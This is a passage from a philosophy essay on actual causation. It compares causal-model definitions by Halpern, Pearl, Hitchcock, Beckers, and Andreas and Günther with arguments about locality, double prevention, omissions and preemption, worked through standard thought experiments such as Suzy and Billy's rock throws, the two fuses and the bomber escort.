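where A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. The loading plainly did nothing to the prisoner. Yet Halpern and Pearl's original definition, from 2001, counts it as a cause of the death.

Roughly, under that definition the effect must depend on the candidate cause in some contingency, a situation in which some other variables may take values they did not actually have. The effect must also still occur in that situation if the candidate does. In the contingency where B pulls the trigger and C does not shoot, the prisoner dies if A has loaded the gun and lives if A has not, so A's loading counts as a cause of the death.

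No sufficiency chain leads from the loading to the death. The only arrow out of A goes to D, so there would be a chain only if the loading were a direct NESS cause of the death. C's shot is sufficient alone, so the loading adds nothing to any set that contains the shot. If we leave out the shot, the only other actual events are the loading and B's restraint, which do not guarantee a death. But there is a connected path, because the arrow from A to D is there whatever B does. So to exclude the loading, we have to require more than a path.

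Later versions of the definition exclude the loading as a cause without mentioning chains. The 2005 version requires the effect to still occur when we make only some of the changes in the contingency. If we remove C's shot but B still does not pull the trigger, the prisoner lives whether or not the gun is loaded. Halpern's 2015 version is simpler. It lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values, and the loading makes no difference if B does not pull the trigger or if C shoots.

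The proof about but-for causes explains why the 2015 repair works. We group the variables held at their actual values with the unchanged parents, and the rest of the argument still holds. So any single event that this version counts as a cause has a sufficiency chain to the effect, even though the definition doesn't mention chains.

Neither repair handles the case in which C shoots only because B does not, so that C = not B. This is the counterexample from the last section, in which the 2005 definition still counts the loading as a cause. It does so because B's pulling the trigger both fires the loaded gun and prevents C's shot, so we cannot remove the shot without changing what B does.

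The 2015 definition does not count the loading as a cause by itself, but it allows several events to be a cause together if none is superfluous. The loading and B's restraint meet this condition. If A had left the gun empty and B had pulled the trigger, C would have held back and the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone would have saved him. The loading is therefore part of a cause of the death, even though nobody fired the gun A loaded and no sufficiency chain leads from the loading to the death.

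## The case for a looser requirement

Suppose that one match lights two fuses, and that both fuses run to the same bomb. Either would be enough to set it off. With C for the striking of the match, D₁ and D₂ for the burning of the fuses, and E for the explosion, the equations are:

D₁ = C

D₂ = C

E = D₁ or D₂

All four variables have the value 1. The explosion depends on the match, because setting C to 0 leaves both fuses unlit. But neither fuse is a direct difference-maker for the explosion, because the bomb still goes off if we put out one fuse while the other burns. Every path from the match to the explosion goes through one of the fuses, so no difference chain links the two events.

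Someone who wants a chain between every cause and its effect could keep the strongest form of the requirement and deny that the match caused the explosion. They could instead require only direct NESS causation at each link, rather than direct difference-making, so that either fuse completes a sufficiency chain. Or they could let the fuses make the difference jointly, which gives the chain {C}, {D₁, D₂}, {E}.

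Denying that the match caused the explosion is hard to accept. With only one fuse, a difference chain would have linked them, and it is hard to see how lighting a second fuse as well could stop the match from being a cause. Denial also implies that nothing in the model caused the explosion, since the fuses have no difference chain to it either. The other two responses both give the right answer here, but they give different answers about the two fires that reach a building together, since each fire has a sufficiency chain to the burning but no joint chain.

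### Active routes

*The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock 2001) gives an influential definition under which the match is not a cause, though Hitchcock did not set out to exclude it. We test one path, or "route", from X to Z at a time, holding the variables on other routes between them at their actual values unless they also lie on the route being tested. The route is active if changing X would still change Z. One event causes another if and only if an active route connects them in an appropriate model.

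The definition works well for the trainee assassin, whose supervisor would have fired if the trainee had not. If we hold fixed that the supervisor does not fire, the victim's death depends on the trainee's shot. Lewis needed the bullet in flight as an intermediate event, but Hitchcock needs only the arrow from the shot to the death. He remarks that the account would work equally well if the guns killed by unmediated action at a distance. An active route therefore need not contain intermediate events.

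However, a route has to work alone. When we test the route through the first fuse, we hold the second fuse at its actual value of 1, and the bomb explodes whatever happens to the match. The same happens with the fuses reversed, so neither route is active. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, raises this objection with a model of the same form and sees no obvious way to fix the problem while holding variables only at their actual values.

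The gang leader's case also makes the verdict look arbitrary. If the model has one variable for the leader and one for the follower, the route through the follower is active. The leader's direct route to the death contains no variable to hold fixed, so the test of the other route is the but-for test, which the leader passes. If we add a variable for the leader's own bullet, the model has the same form as the one for the match and the two fuses, and the leader is no longer a cause. Hitchcock noticed in another example that direct routes cannot be factored out, and thought this was in their nature.

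He also offers a weaker test, designed for symmetric overdetermination. We may change the values of variables that are not on the route, as long as the events on the route and the effect would still have happened. If we put out the second fuse, the first still burns and the bomb still explodes. The explosion now depends on the match, so the route is "weakly active".

This test is too easy to pass. The set of variables we change may be empty, in which case the test reduces to but-for dependence, whatever the route. If Suzy throws and Billy does not, the shattering depends on her throw, so even the path from her throw through her hit and then Billy's hit is weakly active, although Billy never threw a rock. For a but-for cause, requiring a weakly active route therefore adds nothing to requiring a connected path. The test also counts loading a gun that nobody fires as a cause of the prisoner's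 death, because we may suppose that the gun is fired and the other gunman holds back, since the prisoner would still have died.

In a footnote, Hitchcock mentions that we sometimes judge causation by the net effect along all routes, or along some of them. This is closer to what we need to handle the example of the two fuses.

### Holding actual events fixed

According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), the definitions by Halpern and Pearl remain the most influential, although a universal definition of actual causation has proved elusive. Halpern's 2015 version is the simplest of them. It says that X = x is a cause of Y = y when

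1. X = x and Y = y both happened,
2. there are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables with actual values w, such that setting X ← x′ and W ← w gives Y a value different from y, and
3. no smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

X may be one variable or several. Halpern restricts W to its actual values because, when we argue that Suzy and not Billy broke the bottle, we point to what actually happened. Unlike Hitchcock, he lets us choose which events to hold fixed, and we may choose none. Every but-for cause of an effect therefore counts as a cause of it, so the match counts as a cause of the explosion.

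Any single event X = x that this definition accepts has not only a sufficiency chain to the effect, as we have seen, but also a joint chain, which we can build as follows:

1. Set X ← x′ and W ← w, recalculate, and list the variables whose values are no longer the actual ones. The list includes X and Y but nothing in W.
2. Every listed variable except X still follows its own equation, so it can have changed only because one of its parents did. Remove any listed variable that has no path to Y, since its change cannot have affected Y.
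3. Put the rest in an order in which parents come before their children: X, V₁, …, Vₙ, Y. Take as stages {X}, {X, V₁}, {X, V₁, V₂} and so on, up to the stage that contains Vₙ, and then {Y}.
4. To check a step, give the events in one stage their new values and hold everything else at its actual value. The next variable's changed parents are all in that stage, and its other parents did not change. Its equation therefore gives the same new value as in step 1.

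In Suzy's case, we hold Billy's failure to hit fixed, and the list is her throw, her hit and the shattering. In the match case, we hold nothing fixed, and the list includes both fuses. Halpern and Pearl prove a result similar to the pruning in step 2 for their 2005 definition, showing that the variables in what they call the active causal process can all be taken to lie on paths from the cause to the effect.

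Requiring a joint chain would therefore not exclude any single event that Halpern's definition accepts, so the requirement would be harmless but redundant for anyone who already accepts the definition.

### Sufficiency along a network

Beckers works with sets of events too, but asks what they guarantee. He proposes that C = c causes E = e if there are a set W = w of other actual events and a network N of variables, including E, such that

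1. setting C to c and W to w gives every variable in N its actual value, whatever values we give the variables outside N, and
2. for some other value c′, setting C to c′ and W to w does not guarantee E = e in this way along N or any part of it.

For the match, W can be empty and N can consist of the first fuse and the explosion. Striking the match guarantees that this fuse burns and the bomb explodes, even if we put out the second fuse, whereas not striking it guarantees neither. The network therefore needs to include only one branch, even though the other would also have been enough. The second condition excludes some events whose absence would have guaranteed the effect through the same network, as with a railway switch.

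Any single event that is a cause by this definition has a sufficiency chain to the effect. W alone cannot guarantee E through any part of the network, because it would then also guarantee E when C is set to c′. We can therefore trace direct NESS causes back from E to C as in the proof about but-for causes, replacing the unchanged parents with W and whatever it guarantees.

The definition is broader than Halpern's for single events. Beckers proves that it accepts every single-event cause that Halpern's does. It also accepts each of the two fires, which have no joint chain to the burning, as a cause.

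### Events that are only parts of a cause

Under Halpern's definition, the two fires together cause the burning, but neither does alone. He calls each fire part of a cause, and suggests that what we call causes in ordinary language are often such parts. The proof above still works for a joint cause if we put all its events in the opening stage, but it does not establish a separate chain for each part.

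The loaded gun example shows how little one part of a joint cause may contribute. In the version where the other gunman shoots only because the first does not, a joint chain leads from the loading and the first gunman's restraint together, through the other gunman's shot, to the death. The restraint accounts for the shot, and the loading contributes only at the last step, from the shot to the death.

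Requiring each part to have its own sufficiency chain would exclude the loading and keep the two fires. A voting example that Halpern takes from Glymour and colleagues shows that this is not always enough. Five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first disagrees with them, the first voter's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three vote against it, so the round-up wins.

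The third person's vote against the round-up is part of a cause of its winning. If the second and third voters had both voted the other way, the round-up would have lost by three votes to two, but neither change alone would have been enough. The third vote also has a sufficiency chain. The first person's vote for the round-up and the last three votes against it guarantee that it wins whatever the second person does, but the first, fourth and fifth votes do not guarantee this without the third.

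Halpern and Beckers agree that only the first two votes should count as causes. Beckers reports that his network definition gives this result, but the third vote meets both of his conditions when the first, fourth and fifth votes serve as W.

An event can also have a sufficiency chain to an effect without being even part of a cause of it. The gang leader's shot is a but-for cause of the death by itself, so Halpern's minimality condition rules out the leader's and follower's shots as a joint cause. The follower's shot is therefore not part of any cause, even though it also hit the victim. Rosenberg and Glymour called this result "morally intolerable". Beckers's definition counts the follower's shot as a cause. It is odd that Halpern's does not, since it counts each of the two fuses as part of a cause of the explosion.

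### A model that is silent about the effect

In their 2025 theory of factual difference-making, Holger Andreas and Mario Günther remove information from the model until it no longer settles whether the cause or the effect happened, then ask whether the effect follows once they put the cause back. They use this test instead of asking what would have happened without the cause.

The removal must preserve as many of the actual values as possible, along with the equations of everything downstream of the cause. Any value we remove that is neither upstream nor downstream of the cause must be more "deviant" than its opposite. An event usually counts as more deviant than its absence, and the breach of a moral norm as more deviant than compliance. We then intervene to set the cause and the values we kept, and the effect must follow from these and the remaining equations.

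For the match, we can't keep the burning of either fuse, because we could infer from it both that someone struck the match and that the bomb exploded. So we keep no values. When we add the striking of the match, both fuses burn and the bomb explodes, so striking the match is a cause of the explosion.

Andreas and Günther argue that the theory's success with hard cases is a reason to stop thinking of causes counterfactually. Ackermans (2025), in *Factual Difference-Making is Equivalent to a Counterfactual Theory*, replies by proving the theory equivalent to a partly counterfactual one. To apply this second theory, we imagine a complete situation in which neither the cause nor the effect happens but which is otherwise as close as possible to the actual one. We then keep only the facts the two situations share, add the cause, and check whether the effect follows with everything else left open.

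Ackermans also gives a fully counterfactual theory, in which the remaining variables start from their values in the imagined situation. It agrees with Andreas and Günther's theory on every case they discuss but counts slightly more events as causes. In one of his examples, A, B and C all happen. When C happens, E happens if A and B both happen or both don't. When C does not happen, E happens only if at least one of A and B does. C is a cause of E only in the fully counterfactual theory. In that theory, we imagine that none of the events happened and then add C. A and B are both absent, so E happens. In Andreas and Günther's theory, we can keep A or B but not both. Whether the other happens is left open, so E does not follow from C.

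In *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, Beckers (2026) gives a simpler proof that the theory has a counterfactual equivalent. Suppose the effect follows from the kept facts and the cause. If it also followed from those facts and the cause's absence, it would follow from the facts alone, since the cause either happens or does not. So the kept facts leave open whether the effect occurs exactly when adding the cause's absence to them would not imply the effect. Beckers also proves the theory equivalent to one that Andreas and Günther presented as a regularity theory. He grants that equivalent definitions may differ in what they treat as basic, but says it is up to Andreas and Günther to explain why that difference matters.

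His other objection concerns deviance. Suppose the assassin's victim survives and reaches a hospital, where a trainee surgeon operates successfully while a supervisor stands by to take over. The equations are the same as for the assassins. But the supervisor's readiness to operate complies with a moral norm, so we may not remove it from the model, and the theory implies that the trainee's operation did not cause the patient to survive. A chain links the trainee to the outcome in both stories, so the presence of a chain cannot explain the different verdicts.

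On whether the theory requires a chain, Beckers says that its test amounts to sufficiency along a network. This would bring a sufficiency chain with it, but his reading is slightly too strong. Suppose that Suzy's rock knocks Billy's out of the air and flies on to break the bottle:

Collision = Suzy and Billy

Shatter = Suzy or (Billy and not Collision)

Suzy and Billy both throw, so all four variables are 1. To test whether Billy's throw is a cause, we must leave open whether Suzy throws, because her throw would imply that the bottle shatters. We must also leave open whether the collision occurs, because it would imply that Billy threw. We then add Billy's throw. If Suzy throws, her rock breaks the bottle, and if she doesn't, nothing stops Billy's rock from breaking it. The bottle shatters either way, so Billy's throw is a cause under the theory.

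No sufficiency chain leads from Billy's throw to the shattering, because Suzy's throw is the only direct NESS cause of the shattering and Billy had no influence on her throw. His throw does not guarantee the shattering along a network either, since it leaves open whether the rocks collide. If we add a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle, we can hold fixed the fact that it did not, and his throw is no longer a cause. Halpern's and Beckers's definitions exclude his throw without the extra variable.

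## The case against any requirement

Even the looser requirements assume that something leads from every cause to its effect. Hall challenges this assumption with a second story about Suzy and Billy, now grown up and pilots in World War III. Suzy is flying a bomber towards an enemy target, and Billy is escorting her in a fighter. He shoots down an enemy fighter, whose pilot Hall calls Enemy, and Suzy then bombs the target as planned. If Billy had not fired, Enemy would have escaped him and shot Suzy down, and the bombing would not have happened.

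This is double prevention, in which an event stops something that would have stopped the effect. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but Hall supposes that the fight takes place hundreds of miles from Suzy and has no effect on her. Even if some light from the explosion reached her plane, it would not supply the continuous series of intermediate *causes* that locality requires, because it would make no difference to whether she drops her bombs.

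Three claims therefore conflict:

1. An event is a cause of any separate event that would not have occurred without it.
2. A series of intermediate causes, continuous in space and time, connects every cause to its effect.
3. The bombing would not have occurred without Billy's shot, and no such series connects them.

Someone who thinks that causes need no connecting process rejects the second claim and keeps the others. There are good reasons to accept the first claim. We would give Billy part of the credit for the mission and say that it succeeded partly because he fired, even after learning that the dependence arises by double prevention. But when Hall informally asked people whether the shot was a cause, they disagreed, and experimenters have since studied such judgments.

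Adding detail to the case makes a hidden connection look even less likely. Suppose that Enemy is waiting for orders from his base when Billy shoots him down. The base would have told him to attack Suzy, but it has been monitoring his transmissions, so it knows he has crashed and sends nothing. Now suppose that the base would have told him to fly home. Enemy is then no threat to Suzy, and the bombing does not depend on Billy's shot. Yet the shot, the crash, Suzy's flight and the bombing can be exactly the same in both versions. We could not tell whether the bombing depended on the shot by examining these events and the space between them, however closely, because the answer depends on what the base would have ordered if Billy had not fired.

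Hall objects that if double prevention counts as action at a distance, almost any laws of nature allow action at a distance. Even among perfectly elastic balls, one collision can prevent a second that would have prevented a third. Only trivial laws, such as a law that nothing ever changes, would satisfy Locality, and we would lose an interesting distinction between kinds of law. But an opponent of Locality could draw the distinction without mentioning causes, by calling laws local if what happens at a place depends only on the state of its surroundings just before. The laws in the bombing story can be local in this sense, since nothing affects Suzy's plane without reaching it. Hall doubts that any substitute for his account of action at a distance will work, but this one seems good enough to answer the objection.

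### Omissions and removed barriers

The standard example of an omission is a gardener who fails to water some plants, which then die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis amended his theory to cover such cases by allowing absences as well as events to be causes and effects. A continuous process may lead from the first wilting leaf to the plants' death, but no such process reaches the plants from the gardener, who may have been abroad all summer.

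Omissions are weaker evidence against Locality than the bombing, because it is less clear that they are causes. If dependence is enough for causation, the causes of Hall's typing include the failure of a meteorite to hit his house and the President's failure to walk in and interrupt him. As *Causing and Nothingness* points out, common sense accepts that Jones's failure to close the fire doors was a cause of the fire but rejects many other causal claims about absences. The paper concludes that a theory on which absences never stand in causal relations does about as much justice to common sense as one on which they do.

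Schaffer (2000), in *Causation by Disconnection*, relies on examples that are harder to dismiss. Pulling a gun's trigger plainly causes it to fire. Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, describes the mechanism Schaffer has in mind. In a cocked gun, a catch called the sear holds back a coiled spring. Pulling the trigger moves the sear, which lets the spring uncoil and drive the striker into the cartridge, which explodes. The trigger only removes what was holding the spring back and does not push the striker, so this too is double prevention.

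Schaffer finds the same pattern in the body. A muscle fibre contracts when calcium stops the protein tropomyosin from preventing the contraction, so even the finger on the trigger moves in this way. A bullet that hits the heart stops it from supplying the oxygen that would have prevented the brain from dying. Schaffer concludes that one type of causation involves no physical connection between cause and effect. Anyone who denies that double prevention is causation would have to say that shooting someone through the heart does not, strictly, cause their death.

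### Gravity with nothing in between

Locality could also fail without any absence or removed barrier. By Newton's law of gravity, the Sun gives the Earth an acceleration of

a = GM/r²

where G is a constant, M is the Sun's mass and r is its distance from the Earth at that moment. Read literally, the law mentions nothing between the two bodies and allows no delay. If the Sun suddenly moved, the Earth's acceleration would change at the same instant.

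People still treated the Sun as a cause. Maudlin's explanation, in *Causation, Counterfactuals, and the Third Factor*, is that we often identify causes by asking how something would behave if nothing acted on it, and then looking for whatever makes it behave differently. Without a force, the Earth would travel in a straight line at constant speed. The Sun's gravity makes it orbit instead, and is therefore the cause, whether or not anything passes between them. Maudlin treats the gun the same way. Guns do not fire if nothing acts on them, so pulling the trigger is a cause "no matter how the trick is done at the microlevel".

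Physicists no longer accept Newton's law as the full truth, and in general relativity changes in gravity travel no faster than light, so gravity does not show that Locality is false in our world. But the example of Newtonian gravity does show that people could believe in unmediated causes without misunderstanding the word "cause", which supports Hall's view that Locality is at best contingent.

Maudlin's own method for tracing remote causes still uses a kind of chain. We draw a diagram in which straight lines stand for objects that nothing is acting on, and the lines bend where objects interact. To find the remote causes of an event, we follow the lines back from it. Two lines can meet on the diagram even if the objects never come near each other, so the method works for Newtonian gravity. Maudlin thinks appearing on such a diagram may well be necessary for being a cause but is unlikely to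 be enough.

### Dowe's quasi-causation

The most direct defence of Locality is to deny that the bombing, the gardener and the gun are cases of causation. Dowe's *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects* defends a theory in which a causal process is the path through space and time of an object with a conserved quantity, such as momentum. A causal interaction occurs where two such paths cross and the objects exchange some of that quantity. A set of these processes and interactions must link every cause to its effect. A rock's flight links a throw to a broken window, for example, but nothing of this kind links Billy's shot to the bombing.

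Dowe calls cases that involve absences "quasi-causation", and defines it in terms of what genuine causes did or would have done. On his definitions, Billy's shot prevented the attack because it interacted with Enemy's flight, which would otherwise have led to the attack by a genuine causal process. The absence of an attack then quasi-caused the bombing, because Suzy's flight genuinely caused the bombing and an attack would have interfered with her flight. Each step involves some genuine causation, but none of it runs from Billy's shot to the bombing.

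Dowe thinks the distinction between causation and quasi-causation hardly matters for practical purposes. We can use quasi-causes as means to our ends and cite them in explanations, and often we cannot tell them from genuine causes. He accepts that holding someone's head under water only quasi-causes her death, because it works by preventing her from getting oxygen, and he suggests that smoking may quasi-cause heart disease in the same way. When people call the drowning causation, he takes them to mean only that it was either causation or quasi-causation.

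This makes the view hard to refute, but also removes much of its support. If our ordinary judgments do not distinguish causation from quasi-causation, they cannot show that causation requires a physical connection. Dowe also points out that his account of quasi-causation is compatible with any theory of causation, including a counterfactual one. So the account helps someone who already accepts a physical requirement describe the awkward cases, but it is not a reason to accept the requirement.

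### Holding back and threatening to hold back

Skow tries to count pulling the trigger as a cause of the gun's firing without giving up Locality. The sear was already holding back the spring when someone pulled the trigger, whereas Enemy had not begun to hold Suzy back when Billy shot him down. Skow calls the gun a case of *interrupting* double prevention and the bombing a case of *blocking* double prevention, and holds that only interrupting is causation.

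Interrupting does not seem to violate Locality, because the trigger acts on the sear where the sear is, and the sear touches the spring. The chain need not include an absence either. Skow counts the sear's ceasing to push on the spring as a change, and therefore a positive event, whereas never having pushed would have been an omission. He also gives the example of two pillars that lean against each other. If you shove one away and the other falls, your shove caused the fall, and everything happened where the pillars touched.

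Skow argues that this holds generally, because anything actually holding a process back must have a local connection to it, whereas a mere threat can be anywhere. He admits that this is not a proof. The argument also assumes that forces do not act at a distance, so it does not apply to Newtonian gravity.

A real case that Skow takes from Michael Moore raises a problem for the distinction. The Skelton brothers were riding to another town to kill a man named Ross, and someone sent a telegram to warn him. Judge Tally telegraphed the operator there and told him not to deliver the warning. The operator obeyed, and the Skeltons killed Ross. Since the warning had not yet begun to hold the Skeltons back, this is blocking, so on this view Tally's telegram was not a cause of the death. If the warning had delayed the killers for even a minute before Tally stopped it, his telegram would have been a cause,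 and it is hard to believe that such a small difference could decide the matter.

### Hall's two concepts of causation

Hall responds by keeping all three conflicting claims and saying that "cause" has different meanings in them. Billy's shot is a cause of the bombing in the sense of dependence, which is what the but-for test checks for, but not in the sense of production, which is the sense that Locality concerns. Suzy's throw at the bottle is a case of production without dependence. Omissions can be causes or effects only in the sense of dependence.

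Hall responds to the complaint that two concepts of causation are an extravagance by arguing that assuming a word has one meaning is a good way to begin an inquiry, but is not evidence that it has only one. Similarly, someone who loses their keys in a room that is half tidy and half cluttered should search the tidy half first, even though the keys are no more likely to be there.

He also gives a reason not to treat dependence as inferior to production. Suppose you care only that your team wins, and it will certainly win if you stay on the sidelines but probably lose if you play. You could help to produce a victory only by playing, but you should stay on the sidelines, because what matters to your decision is how the result depends on what you do. Similarly, Billy can do nothing to help produce the bombing, but whether it happens depends on what he does.

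Someone who accepts this has given up the claim that a continuous process links *every* cause to its effect. The claim now covers only production, and the boundary of production is not sharp. Hall describes a device that fires when it receives two signals, both of which seem to produce the firing. Inside the device, however, one signal merely stops something that would have stopped the other. Hall says that this signal is a producer at one level of description but not at another, and that the level we use depends on context. The gun could also be described at either level, so on this view whether pulling the trigger produced the shot depends partly on how detailed our description is.

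Some cases also seem to fall under neither concept. Suppose that a second escort would have shot Enemy down if Billy had not. The bombing no longer depends on Billy's shot, and the shot still did not produce it. Yet we are inclined to give Billy some credit, as we were when he was the only escort. We would not be inclined to credit him if an impenetrable shield had protected Suzy's plane instead of a second escort. Hall leaves this difference unexplained.

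### A chain through an absence

A causal model of the bombing brings out a chain that the search for a physical process misses. Let F stand for Billy's shot, N for Enemy's shooting Suzy down, S for Suzy's flying her mission and B for the bombing:

N = not F

B = S and not N

Billy fires and Suzy flies (F = 1 and S = 1), so N = 0 and B = 1. If we change F to 0, N changes to 1, so the shot is a direct difference-maker for Enemy's failure to shoot Suzy down. If we change N to 1 and hold S at 1, B changes to 0, so that failure is a direct difference-maker for the bombing. F = 1, N = 0, B = 1 is therefore a difference chain, and the case meets even the strongest form of the requirement inside a model.

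The equations for the gun example have the same form, with the trigger in place of Billy's shot and the sear in place of Enemy. A single arrow can link the gardener's omission to its effect, and the same is true of the Sun's gravity. Each of these counts against Locality if it is a cause, but none counts against requiring a chain in a model.

A difference chain even separates the two cases that trouble Hall. With R for the second escort's shot, the equations for the first case are:

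R = not F

N = not F and not R

B = S and not N

The second escort does not fire, so R = 0. If we hold R at 0 and change F to 0, N changes to 1, and the difference chain through N = 0 is intact. This fits Hall's tentative suggestion to judge the case by holding fixed the second escort's failure to fire. With a shield, R is 1 from the start, whatever Billy does. Changing F then leaves N at 0, so there is no difference chain.

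The absence in the middle may not be enough to rescue Locality as well. Enemy's successive failures to approach, aim and fire would have to form a continuous series between Billy's shot and Suzy's flight, and Hall doubts that absences have definite places. When he is at home, for example, it is unclear whether his absence from the office is at home or in the office. Even if we put each of Enemy's failures where the corresponding event would have happened, the series need not reach Suzy. She might have swerved when Enemy attacked, in which case the attack would have taken place somewhere she never actually flew.

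Tiehen's *The Role Functionalist Theory of Absences* gives a more developed account of absences, treating an omission as an instance of a second-order property, roughly the property of having some other property that plays a certain causal role. This may answer the worry that an absence is nothing at all. But if something the gardener was doing abroad plays that role, the omission is still far from the plants.

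Inside a model, N = 0 must be a direct cause, though it does not need a location. Prevention offers some support for treating it as one. *The Absent Relata Problem* observes that preventers bring about non-occurrences, so if these are effects, some effects are absences. Letting absences have effects is then a small further step. But the problem of the meteorites returns. If we add a variable M for a meteorite's hitting Suzy's plane, the last equation becomes B = S and not N and not M, and M = 0 is a direct difference-maker for the bombing in the same way as N = 0. Anyone who relies on absences as links must either accept all such causes or find a principled way to exclude most of them.

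A rule barring absences from chains would need more than the equations, which do not mark which values are absences. For example, we could replace N with a variable K for Suzy's having a clear run to the target. The equations would then be K = F and B = S ∧ K. Every link would have the value 1, so we would need further information about the values to rule out the chain. Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, supplies it by marking some values as defaults, the states things stay in unless something acts on them. In Gallow's sense, one event produces another if an uninterrupted process links them and every variable in that process departs from its default.

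If Enemy's not shooting Suzy down is a default, it interrupts the process from Billy's shot to the bombing. But if we leave out its variable, N, and substitute N's equation into the next one, we get B = S and F. The shot and the bombing both depart from their defaults and nothing comes between them, so the shot now produces the bombing. Gallow recognises that production depends in this way on which variables we include. He therefore holds that production is sufficient but not necessary for causation, and weakens it to get a relation that does not change when we drop an inessential variable.

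This leaves little room for someone who rejects every requirement, including those within a model. They can say, as some philosophers do, that Billy's shot caused the bombing by dependence alone and that Enemy's failure to attack was not an intermediate cause. But the model contains a chain either way, with one link if N is left out and two if it is included. They would have to insist on including N and show that its actual value cannot be a link. If they do so by denying that absences can be causes, they can no longer use the gardener as a counterexample.

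Opponents of any requirement do better to argue that a chain in a model is too easy to find. As we have seen, every but-for cause has a sufficiency chain to its effect, however far apart the two events are. That chain may consist of one arrow or run through something that never happened, so defenders of the requirement must explain why it counts as a connection. Defenders of Locality can offer a more substantial connection, but they must deny that Billy's shot was a cause in the relevant sense, and then say whether pulling a trigger is one.

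## Preemption and redundancy

Even if chains in a causal model are easy to find, they could still be a good guide to causes, as long as no chain links the effect to an event that didn't cause it. Cases with a backup are a hard test. A chain should link the effect to the event that brought it about and not to the backup. If two events are equally good candidates for the cause, both should have a chain or neither should.

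### Early and late preemption

Suppose that Billy is ready to throw but holds back when he sees Suzy throw. Let C stand for Suzy's throw, D for her rock's hitting the bottle, A for Billy's being ready, B for his rock's hitting the bottle and E for the shattering:

D = C

B = A and not C

E = D or B

C and A are both 1, so D = 1, B = 0 and E = 1. The case works like that of the trainee assassin. Although the shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, it depends on her hit, because Billy has already held back. Her hit in turn depends on her throw, so her throw is a cause under Lewis's 1973 definition. Both steps in this chain also pass the tests for direct difference-makers and direct NESS causes. No chain of any of these kinds links Billy's readiness to the shattering, because B is 0 whether he is ready or not, and his readiness does nothing to guarantee that his rock won't hit.

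This is *early* preemption, because something cuts off the backup before the main process is complete. The original contest, in which Billy throws a split second after Suzy, is *late* preemption. If we reuse the letters and let A stand for Billy's throw, only one equation changes:

B = A and not D

Now only Suzy's hit stops Billy's rock, so the bottle would shatter even without her hit. The shattering doesn't depend on any other event in the model either, so no chain of stepwise dependence can lead to it.

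In his *Postscripts to "Causation"*, Lewis explains the difference by the timing of the intermediate event. It must come late enough that the backup can no longer succeed, but early enough that the backup would not have produced it too. In early preemption some period meets both conditions, and Suzy's hit falls within it. No period does in late preemption, because Billy's rock can still break the bottle until it shatters, and his rock would also have caused the shattering.

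The gap can also close if there are infinitely many backups. Suppose one fails 64 seconds before the effect, another 32 seconds before, another 16 seconds before, and so on. Every backup fails before the effect, but there is no earlier moment by which all of them have failed. Lewis was willing to let his theory go wrong about such a far-fetched case, but not about an ordinary one like two people throwing rocks.

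A difference chain gets Suzy's case right because we hold B at 0 at the step from her hit to the shattering. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, objects to the same move in Halpern's definition. In this model Billy never misses an intact bottle, so the equations rule out a situation in which he throws, Suzy's rock does not hit and his rock still misses. A sufficiency chain is less open to the objection because it needs only some situation in which the bottle survives without Suzy's hit, such as one in which neither of them throws.

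### When one order trumps another

Lewis used to think that all preemption works by cutting, so that a complete chain leads from the cause to the effect and something interrupts the backup's chain. He gave up this view in *Causation as Influence* (2000) because of an example he credits to Bas van Fraassen. A sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. They know they must obey the senior officer if the orders conflict. Either order alone would have been enough, but Lewis judges that the soldiers advance because of the major's order, which *trumps* the sergeant's.

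Let M and S stand for the two orders and R for what the soldiers do, with 0 for silence or no response and 1 for advancing:

R = M if M is not 0

R = S if M is 0

If these are the only values, the equations amount to R = M or S, which is also the equation for symmetric overdetermination, as when two fires reach a building together. So no test that uses only the equation and the actual values can single out the major's order. As with the fires, each order has a sufficiency chain but no difference chain. There is also no chain of stepwise dependence, because the soldiers still advance if we set only one order to 0.

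Now suppose each officer can also shout "Retreat!", which has the value 2. If we change M to 2 and leave S at 1, the soldiers retreat, but if we change S and leave M at 1, they still advance. So the major's order is a direct difference-maker and the sergeant's is not. The direct NESS test now gives the same result. The major's order still guarantees an advance whatever the sergeant shouts, but the sergeant's no longer does, since the major might have ordered a retreat. Adding the major's actual order to the set would make the sergeant's superfluous.

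It is less clear whether the advance depends on the major's order, because the answer depends on what he would have done instead. The but-for test for causal models accepts any alternative value, so "Retreat!" is enough to show dependence. Lewis says that when we suppose an event didn't happen, we normally imagine it cleanly removed from history. On that reading, the major is silent and the soldiers still advance because they obey the sergeant, so the advance does not depend on the major's order.

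The table gives the event that each kind of chain links to the effect.

| | Stepwise dependence | Difference chain | Sufficiency chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early preemption | Suzy's throw | Suzy's throw | Suzy's throw |
| Late preemption | Neither | Suzy's throw | Suzy's throw |
| Trumping, with silence or "Advance!" | Neither | Neither | Both |
| Trumping, with "Retreat!" added | Neither if the alternative is silence; the major's order if it is "Retreat!" | The major's order | The major's order |
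| Symmetric overdetermination | Neither | Neither | Both |

Whether the sergeant's order was a cause depends here only on what the major could have ordered. If the sergeant could have ordered a retreat but the major could not, both orders would still have sufficiency chains.

Dyrkolbotn finds the same oddity in a poisoning. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose, Julie gives him a whole one, and he dies. If Julie could have given nothing, only her dose has a sufficiency chain to the death. But if the least she could have given was half a dose, Jane's half guaranteed the death whatever Julie gave, so both doses have such a chain. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on Julie's options, and thinks that Jane contributed either way. The chains follow the same pattern as with the two officers, yet it is much more tempting to deny that the sergeant was a cause than to deny that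 Jane was, since her poison was in Bob's body.

### Quasi-dependence

Lewis first tried to repair his theory by allowing each link in a causal chain to be either dependence or *quasi-dependence*. In *Postscripts to "Causation"*, he takes the process that runs from Suzy's throw to the shattering and, much as Hall does, compares it with matching processes under the same laws but in other surroundings. In most of these, Billy is absent and the shattering depends on the throw, so Lewis says that the actual shattering quasi-depends on the throw.

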